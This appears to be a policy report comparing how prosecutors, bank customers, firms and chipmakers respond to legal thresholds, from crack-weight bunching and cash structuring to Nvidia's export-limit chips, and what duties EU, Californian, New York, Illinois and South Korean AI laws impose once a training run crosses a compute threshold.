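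The prosecutors' other cases suggest a habit. Those with cases at 280 grams also tended to have more at the new five-year threshold of 28 grams and, before the law changed, at the old ten-year threshold of 50 grams. They kept the habit when they moved to another district, and their new colleagues began to do the same. Judges with many cases at 280 grams showed no such pattern at the other thresholds.

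Prosecutors probably use conspiracy charges to reach a higher total, since they can then count more of a group's sales. Among Black and Hispanic defendants who faced a conspiracy charge, the share at 280–290 grams rose by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points among those who did not.

### Pushed up or bargained down?

Bjerk (2017), in *Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes*, had explained the bunching in the opposite way, as a form of leniency. He studied more than 63,000 cases involving five drugs from fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and for every drug he found more defendants just above the thresholds than just below. He thought it very unlikely that prosecutors could negotiate a weight upwards. He believed that defendants with larger amounts were bargaining down, and that prosecutors agreed to reduce the weight as far as the threshold but no further.

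If defendants had bargained down to 280 grams from higher amounts, there should be fewer cases above 290 grams, but there were slightly more. Defendants who go to trial have struck no bargain, yet the share of their cases at 280–290 grams rose by 6.7 percentage points, about twice the overall rise. This comparison is weaker because defendants who choose a trial differ from those who plead guilty, but it is hard to reconcile with bargaining as the main cause.

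A comparison between prosecutors supports the same conclusion. Tuttle identified those who had bunched cases at 50 grams before 2010 and examined their later cases. Compared with their colleagues, their share of cases was 8 percentage points lower below 280 grams, 6 points higher at 280–290 grams, and about the same above that range.

A third possibility is that nobody exaggerates. A prosecutor with evidence of half a kilogram might stop counting at the threshold, because counting more would add work and change little. Before 2010 that prosecutor would have stopped at 50 grams, so the new cases at 280 grams should have come from the old cluster at 50. But the share at 50–60 grams fell by only half a percentage point, far too little to account for the 3.3-point rise at 280. For crack, then, the evidence favours Tuttle's reading that some prosecutors raised the weight. They may have done so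 without inventing drugs, by adding real sales they would once have ignored or by relying on thin testimony. The question is still open for the other drugs, because their thresholds did not change in these years.

### What the threshold did to sentences

Bjerk had another reason to doubt that anyone would raise a crack weight. He found no difference in sentence length between crack defendants just above and just below either threshold, whereas across all five drugs, defendants just above the ten-year threshold received about two years more than those just below it. Crack defendants just below the ten-year threshold already received 10.7 years on average, and those just below the five-year threshold received 6.3 years. The guidelines treated crack harshly, and crack defendants tended to have longer criminal records, which raised their sentences further and made most of them ineligible for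 the safety valve.

Tuttle reproduced this result for the two years Bjerk had studied. When cases up to 2015 were included, the average sentence was 9.6 years at 270–280 grams and 11.4 years at 280–290. Tuttle attributes this gap to the guidelines becoming more lenient for amounts below 280 grams, which meant the minimum made more difference. The minimum rises by five years at 280 grams, but the average sentence did not rise there in 2011 and 2012, and it rose by only about two years over the longer period.

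It is not obvious why prosecutors would push cases over a line that at first barely changed the average sentence. The average may hide the effect on defendants like Dossie, whom a judge would have treated leniently. Prosecutors may also use the threat of a mandatory minimum to persuade defendants to plead guilty or testify against others.

The Fair Sentencing Act still achieved much of what Congress intended. Tuttle estimates that it shortened crack sentences by about 1.3 years on average, and that it would have shortened them more if prosecutors had not responded.

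### Whose cases moved

The share of defendants at 280–290 grams rose by 3.4 percentage points among Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points among white defendants. The later period included only 544 white defendants, about nine of whom were in that range. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Tuttle ran 500 simulations that randomly assigned white defendants to the range at the rate for Black and Hispanic defendants. Six produced a gap as large as the real one.

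Differences in the crimes themselves don't seem to explain the gap. Before 2010, when there was little reason to adjust weights between 60 and 280 grams, weights in that range were distributed almost identically in both groups. The gap also persists among defendants with similar schooling or the same kind of charge, although it is not statistically significant among those with the longest criminal records.

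Tuttle then compared states by how often people there had searched Google for a racial slur. For Black and Hispanic defendants, the share at 280–290 grams rose by 3.9 percentage points in the states with more such searches and by 2.0 points in the others. For white defendants, there was no clear difference. Tuttle treats this as suggestive evidence of prejudice. It can't support a much stronger conclusion, because one can infer little about any one prosecutor from a state's search habits, and the prosecutors' files don't include a defendant's race.

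Earlier research had mixed results. Rehavi and Starr (2015) followed federal cases, mostly outside drug crime, from arrest to sentence and found that the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times higher for Black people than for comparable white people. Rhodes, Kling and colleagues (2015), in *Federal Sentencing Disparity*, looked for gaming of drug amounts near the thresholds and, by Tuttle's account, concluded that it did not affect Black and Hispanic defendants differently. Tuttle objects that they looked only at a narrow band around each threshold, such as 400 to 600 grams for a threshold of 500, while a prosecutor who raises a case from 200 grams to 500 moves it into that band from outside. They also could not separate gaming from the usual clustering at round numbers.

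### Control and proof

Whether a measurement is distorted upwards or downwards depends on who controls it and what that person wants. A drug dealer wants a low total weight, but prosecutors put the total together, and some of them want a high one. In California, by contrast, many prosecutors used their control over strikes to spare defendants a life sentence. An AI developer counts its own training compute and has reason to prefer a low figure, so any distortion should make the count too low.

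Control over the weight also depends on how hard it is to prove a false or doubtful number. On 17 June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four in *Alleyne v. United States* that any fact that raises a mandatory minimum must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. Most defendants plead guilty and never face a jury, but the ruling strengthened their bargaining position. They could now refuse to accept a weight that a prosecutor could show to be likely but could not prove to that standard.

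In the prosecutors' files, 9.1 percent of crack cases were recorded at 280–290 grams in 2011–2013, and 6.8 percent in 2014–2016. Tuttle also compared the months before and after the ruling with the same months in other years, and found a much larger drop of 13 to 17 percentage points, because bunching had surged shortly before the ruling. These estimates are imprecise, and only the one from the widest window of months is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The share of cases above 290 grams did not fall, which is what one would expect if the ruling mattered mainly where the evidence for the weight was weak.

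Two months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told prosecutors not to charge the drug amounts that trigger a minimum sentence against nonviolent defendants with short criminal records. His policy probably accounts for little of the drop, because more than two-thirds of the defendants at 280–290 grams had records too long to qualify. Bunching also didn't change when a later Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, withdrew the policy in 2017. Stricter proof requirements seem to have reduced the practice, but about three-quarters of the earlier share remained.

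## What do people do at cut-offs they measure and report themselves?

Bank customers choose how much cash to hand over, employers how many people to hire, and chip companies how fast their chips run. They can all work out in advance which side of a legal line they will fall on, as AI developers can with training compute. Drug defendants, by contrast, have little say in the official drug weight, because prosecutors put it together.

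### Cash deposits below $10,000

American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. The report is free to the customer and doesn't stop the deposit, but it draws official attention to the money, which some customers would rather avoid. The simplest way to prevent a report is to split a deposit of $18,000 into two of $9,000, which lawyers call *structuring*. Banks must add up the cash transactions they know a customer made in a day, so a careful customer spreads deposits over several days or banks.

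Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who splits a transaction to evade the report, even if the money was honestly earned and every deposit slip is accurate. If two customers each deposit $9,000 twice in a week, and one does it to prevent a report while the other does not, only the first has committed a crime. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the customer was also breaking another federal law or the deposits were part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

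Courts came to disagree about whether a customer had to know that structuring was illegal to be convicted of it. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, decisions were uniform until 1993, when one federal appeals court let defendants argue that they had not known. The Supreme Court settled the question a year later in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994).

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno, Nevada, $160,000 from playing blackjack and had a week to pay, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. He came back with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, he went to several local banks in a limousine the casino had lent him and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. He clearly meant to prevent a report, but the law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully". The Court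 held by five votes to four that prosecutors therefore had to prove he knew it was a crime to split up transactions to avoid a report, which is called structuring.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, described people who might do the same thing without any criminal purpose. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to avoid a report that could prompt a tax audit. Someone else might worry that a report would attract burglars, or want to keep a former spouse from learning about the money.

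Congress responded within the year by deleting the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams recounts in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors still have to prove that a customer meant to evade the report, but they no longer have to prove that the customer knew this was illegal.

The wider offense caught some people who had done nothing else wrong. Civil forfeiture allowed the government to take their money without charging them. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and regularly made deposits of less than $10,000. The government never charged her with a crime and eventually dropped the case. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that the money came from a lawful source in about 90% of the structuring investigations it had sampled. By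 then the IRS had promised to stop seizing lawfully earned money in such cases except in unusual circumstances, and in 2019 Congress limited these seizures by law.

A rule against staying below a threshold on purpose is harder to apply than the threshold alone, because officials have to infer motive from a pattern of numbers that many honest businesses also produce.

### French firms with 49 employees

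Many French labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. During the years economists have studied most closely, a firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a more elaborate procedure for large layoffs. Hiring the fiftieth worker therefore cost a firm much more than that worker's salary.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate those costs. More than twice as many firms had exactly 49 employees as had exactly 50, the threshold. Using a model in which better-managed firms grow larger, they estimated that the laws would have to cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor to produce the observed distribution of firm sizes.

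Even a cost that small can cause this much bunching, because a firm deciding whether to hire a fiftieth worker compares the value of that person's work with the extra cost of employing all fifty. Many firms can forgo one worker without losing much. The losses to the economy come from productive firms that stay small and from workers who would have had jobs in them. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total at 3.4 percent of national income if wages cannot fall far enough to absorb the cost.

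These estimates assume that a firm reporting 49 employees really has 49. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, of the French statistical agency, checked this in 2010 by comparing sources. The drop at 50 employees was pronounced in tax records, where firms state their own headcount, but much weaker in payroll declarations, which list workers individually. Some of the difference may be innocent, because there are several reasonable ways to count part-time and temporary staff. Still, a good part of firms' apparent restraint in staying below 50 seems to have come from how they reported their headcount, although the comparison does not give an exact share. Among the Pakistani wage earners, by contrast, most of the response was a real change rather than a difference in reporting.

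In 2019, France changed how it applies the 50-employee threshold. Many duties now begin only after a firm has stayed at or above the threshold for five years in a row. A firm can therefore grow briefly without taking on these duties, but it can also restart the count by dipping to 49 employees in the fifth year.

### American companies near $75 million

Many American rules for listed companies depend on *public float*, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal financial controls. Companies with a float below $75 million never had to comply, because regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for them and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

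Between 1993 and 2002, the number of companies just below $75 million was no higher than expected. Between 2003 and 2015 there was a statistically significant but fairly modest surplus, nearly all of it before 2010. Oddly, the surplus faded just as the exemption became permanent. One plausible reason is that regulators had made audits cheaper by relaxing the auditing standard in 2007.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, looked at several float thresholds and found significant bunching. They estimated that the disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value. A summary of the same research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), lists four rule changes since 1992. The earliest let companies with a float below $25 million disclose less.

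Estimating what the rules cost companies from the number bunched just below $75 million requires an assumption about how hard it is to keep the float down. If it is easy, a modest surplus means that the rules are cheap, because few companies bothered to avoid them. If it is hard, the same surplus could mean that the rules are expensive but most companies had no practical way to avoid them. Nobody observes that difficulty directly, so the bunching is compatible with quite different costs. The same ambiguity would arise if only a few AI models appeared just below a compute threshold.

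A company can lower its float by issuing fewer shares, paying out cash, or publishing bad news before the date on which the float is measured. It can't simply state a lower figure, because the market sets the share price. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies with an incentive to stay small invested less, paid more to shareholders and disclosed more bad news than larger companies, which points to real changes in behaviour. Companies also had some discretion in reporting, because they have to judge which large shareholders count as insiders. There is no published split between real changes and reporting choices comparable to the Pakistani one.

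### The A800 and the H800

The best-documented case of a company designing its product around a threshold involves AI chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited Chinese military modernization and surveillance as the reasons, and said officials would presume that most applications should be denied. A chip that exceeded the limits was therefore nearly impossible to sell in a very large market.

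The rule applied to chips that met two conditions. One concerned computing speed. To get a chip's score, one multiplies the trillions of operations it performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit for this score, which BIS now calls *total processing performance* (TPP), was 4,800. The other condition was based on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this limit as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, exactly the speed of the A100.

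A chip needed a license only if it met the conditions for both computing speed and connection speed, so Nvidia had to lower only one of the two. It cut the A100's connection speed to 400 GB/s, left the computing speed unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. Nvidia confirmed the new chip on 7 November 2022, a month after the rule came out, but officials had already told it in late August to stop selling the A100 and the newer H100 to China without a license. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800.

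The table gives approximate figures from the chips' specifications. *Performance density*, which BIS added in 2023, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
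| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

The H800 scored more than three times the computing limit and was still legal to sell. Its slower connections made training less efficient, but engineers could partly make up for this in software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

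### The redesign of 2023 and the H20

BIS took a year to respond, and in October 2023 it dropped connection speed from the test and relied on computing power. Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency's explanation that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

Under the new rule, a data-center chip needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. This requirement covered the A800 and the H800. A lower band, treated somewhat more lightly, began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

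The density limits addressed a problem similar to structuring. Under a limit on speed alone, a company could sell several small chips, each below the limit, that together did the work of one large chip. Small chips with modern circuits are dense, so the new rule covered many of them. A chip could still fall outside the rule if it was slow for its size.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did that. Reports of it appeared in November 2023, within about a month. Its TPP of 2,368 was 32 points below the 2,400 line, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the rule's other test would have covered it.

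This time, Nvidia had to give up much more computing speed to stay under the limits. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed, whereas the A800 had kept all of the A100's. But the 2023 limits did not cover conn
ection speed or memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full connection speed and faster memory than the H100 has. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a trained model. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but quite a good one for serving users, a result the new limits were not meant to produce.

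The chips were lawful and Nvidia sold them openly, but officials objected. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 stayed on sale for more than a year. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory speed or connection speed, the two quantities the 2023 limits had left out.

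The administration reversed the ban after three months and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### A limit drawn around a chip

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. JD Supra reports that the US government would receive a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Exporters still need a license, but officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

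Nvidia had previously designed chips to fit the limits, but this time the government set the limits to allow chips that already existed. It named two examples, Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from its competitor AMD. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the new limit.

The January rule also makes it harder to design a new chip to fall just within the cut-off. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. Exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, which rules out a special version for the Chinese market. These conditions make the manufacturer's own figures much less important.

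Although the United States had permitted exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, China was restricting imports to encourage its own chip industry. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in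 Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The chips never enter China, so limits on exports to China don't stop this. On 19 November 2026, BIS brought in a rule against it, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in certain other countries. The rule also requires a license for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Passing chips on is a form of evasion, since it doesn't involve a redesigned chip.

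"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. The threshold now applies to the total computing power a customer can use instead of the speed of one chip. An operator might split a customer's work among several smaller sites to stay under the threshold, so the rule adds together data centers that share work over a network. It also applies when a data center takes on such customers after buying the chips.

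On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might add the sites together. It also suggested that they consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice that may help an operator obey the rule, but it may also help one stay just below the 12 million cut-off. The rule is too new for anyone to know which will be more common.

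### How the responses compare

| Threshold | Response | Time to respond | Was it lawful? | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in cash | Splitting deposits | Days | Not since 1986 | Made the offense easier to prove in 1994; limited seizures in 2019 |
| 50 employees | Hiring fewer people, or reporting fewer | Unclear; the laws were old when the data began | Hiring fewer was; false reporting was not | Required five years above the line for many duties |
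| $75 million float | Holding down the value of outside shares | About a year | Mostly | Made the exemption permanent in 2010 |
| 2022 chip limits | A800 and H800 | One month and five months | Yes | Changed the limits after a year |
| 2023 chip limits | H20 | About a month | Yes | Required a license after 18 months, then relented |

Nvidia responded faster than the government both times. It knew its own designs, needed no approval for a new one, and stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. BIS had to notice the response, decide whether it mattered, and write a rule that would still work after Nvidia responded again.

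A company that stays below a well-chosen line may be doing roughly what the law intended, even if it adjusts quickly. The first chip limits let Nvidia comply while preserving most of what the government wanted to restrict, but the second forced it to give up most of a chip's computing speed. Avoidance does the most harm when the measured quantity is easy to reduce and only loosely related to the danger, as the A800's connection speed was.

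Like Nvidia, AI developers have technical skill and control the measured quantity, but they may not share its motive for staying below the cut-off. A chip above the export limits was almost impossible to sell in China, while a model above a compute threshold is generally still legal to sell if its developer meets the duties that come with it. How hard a developer would work to stay below the threshold depends on how burdensome those duties are.

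## What do AI laws require once a training run crosses the threshold?

A company can legally train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but doing so gives it duties, such as testing the model for dangers or publishing a safety plan, and it risks a penalty only if it neglects them. A drug-weight threshold, by contrast, raises the punishment for something that is already a crime. The step height for an AI developer is the cost of complying or, if it doesn't comply, the possible penalty discounted by the chance that no regulator notices.

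### The European presumption

The EU AI Act places some duties on every *provider* of a general-purpose model, roughly a company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give necessary information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers based outside the EU must generally also appoint a representative inside it. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current wording.

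Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. Under Article 51, as published by the European Commission, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations can still belong to the class if tests show such capabilities, and its provider must then report it. But the presumption doesn't apply to that model, so in a dispute someone has to demonstrate what it can do. Staying below the threshold mainly spares the provider from having to prove that its model is harmless.

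*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. The second deadline can fall before training has finished. *Recital 112*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, points out that large training runs need considerable planning and that providers allocate the compute in advance.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. This helps a provider whose model took a great deal of compute to train but turned out mediocre. A company that advertises its new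 model as the best on the market would struggle to make that argument.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models in the systemic-risk class. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to the Commission's guidance. A provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

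The Commission can add a single model to the class without changing the rule, which makes the European threshold harder to exploit than the 2022 chip limits were. BIS had to rewrite its rule to cover the A800. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure by a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

### What the systemic-risk class adds

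Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. It can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by convincing the Commission that another approach is adequate.

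Crossing the threshold adds more duties for open-source providers than for others. Below it, they don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. They lose this exemption when their model enters the systemic-risk class, so they take on those two duties along with the new ones.

The maximum fine, by contrast, is the same on both sides of the threshold. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for any provider of a general-purpose model that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The 3 percent limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Passing 10^25 does give the provider more duties to breach. The Commission can also fine a provider solely for giving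 a false compute figure in response to a request for information.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the four added duties. The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the threshold, the notification procedure or the fines.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice. If they fail, it can demand information, inspect a model, require changes, impose a fine, or ask a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

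The Commission has started to use these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised that possibility in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026). By late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) reports, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These steps still fall far short of a recall, but a company deciding whether to cross 10^25 now has to take the possibility seriously.

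### California's two thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as one that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies and subsidiaries, so a rich company can't stay below the revenue threshold by placing its models in a small subsidiary.

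A developer that passes only the compute threshold has fairly light duties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report that includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It has 15 days to tell the state about a *critical safety incident*, such as a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. It also may not punish safety staff who report dangers.

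A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it would take precautions, how it protects its models from theft and how it manages risks from using them internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

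The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to publish a required document, conceals an incident or breaks its own framework. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a frontier model has legal duties but does not face this penalty, although its employees can sue over retaliation. For that start-up, the revenue threshold matters far more than the compute threshold. A company that already earns billions takes on all the duties, and the risk of a penalty, when it trains its first model above 10^26 operations.

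The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A developer must say how it approaches ten listed subjects, but the statute doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer has to stop. The attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its own commitments, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little. This flexibility reduces the burden developers take on when they cross the threshold, but it may also reduce the safety benefit of the requirements.

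### Earlier American thresholds

SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as Executive Order 14110 (DLA Piper, 2025). The order mainly required companies to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the federal government. It had no second condition based on revenue.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required more. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. That was close to Clark's estimate for a run of that size, so in 2024 the two conditions would have covered much the same models. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more and more models above 10^26. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones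 might prove just as dangerous. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that he then commissioned an expert report, on which SB 53 draws heavily, and that the new law left out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements.

Legislators scaled back SB 53 further before passing it. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

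### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She had complained that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses both of California's thresholds.

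The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the outside audits that California had dropped. Illinois is the first state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the audit report with any necessary redactions.

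South Korea's AI Basic Act covers many uses of AI, and most of its duties do not depend on training compute. One article adds safety duties for systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree.

| | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 22 January 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | 10^26, with further conditions on how advanced and risky the system is |
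| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties | None for these duties |
| Managing risk | Published framework | Published framework | Assess and reduce risks; send results to the ministry |
| Independent audit | No | Every year | No |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Maintain a system to monitor and respond to them |
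| Registration of large developers | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs | None at this threshold |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (about $20,000), for ignoring a corrective order |

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring permission to cross the threshold. A large frontier developer there may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, and neither state has to approve the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

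South Korea's maximum fine is so small that a large company could ignore it. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A Korean developer may still comply to protect its reputation or its relations with the ministry, but the fine gives it little financial reason to manipulate its compute.

### A developer with two models

California defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company acquires that status through a past act, much as a person acquires a strike under a three-strikes law, and the statute sets no date on which the status ends. A company that starts a training run intending to exceed 10^26 operations appears to meet the definition even before the run reaches that number.

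Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains Model A with 2 × 10^26 operations. The next year it trains Model B with 9 × 10^25 operations, starting from scratch because any further training of Model A would be added to the original run's total. The company is still a large frontier developer, but most of the law does not apply to Model B.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
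| Cover the model in the published framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a report at release | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows differ because the whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of any *foundation model*, the statute's term for a general-purpose model of any size. SB 53 therefore protects a safety engineer who warns the attorney general that Model B could help someone build a biological weapon. An engineer at a company that had trained only Model B would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

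Crossing the threshold once therefore affects a developer's later duties much less than a strike affected later sentences. A strike doubled the sentence for any new felony. A developer that has already trained a frontier model can avoid nearly all the duties for its next model, except some protections for employees, by keeping it below the threshold, even if better methods have made the new model more capable than the old one.

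The other laws treat such a company somewhat differently. New York copied the words "has trained" but not the whistleblower chapter, so the status has even less effect there on a smaller model. Illinois protects employees who report dangers, but it defines those dangers by reference to frontier models, which excludes Model B. The Illinois law also uses the present tense, covering a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. Read literally, that might release a company once it stopped training such models, even if it still sold Model A. A court would probably reject that reading, because the law also regulates the deployment and operation of frontier models.

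In the EU, most of the added duties apply model by model. A provider that has one systemic-risk model and another model below the threshold has only the ordinary duties for the second, unless the second has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it.

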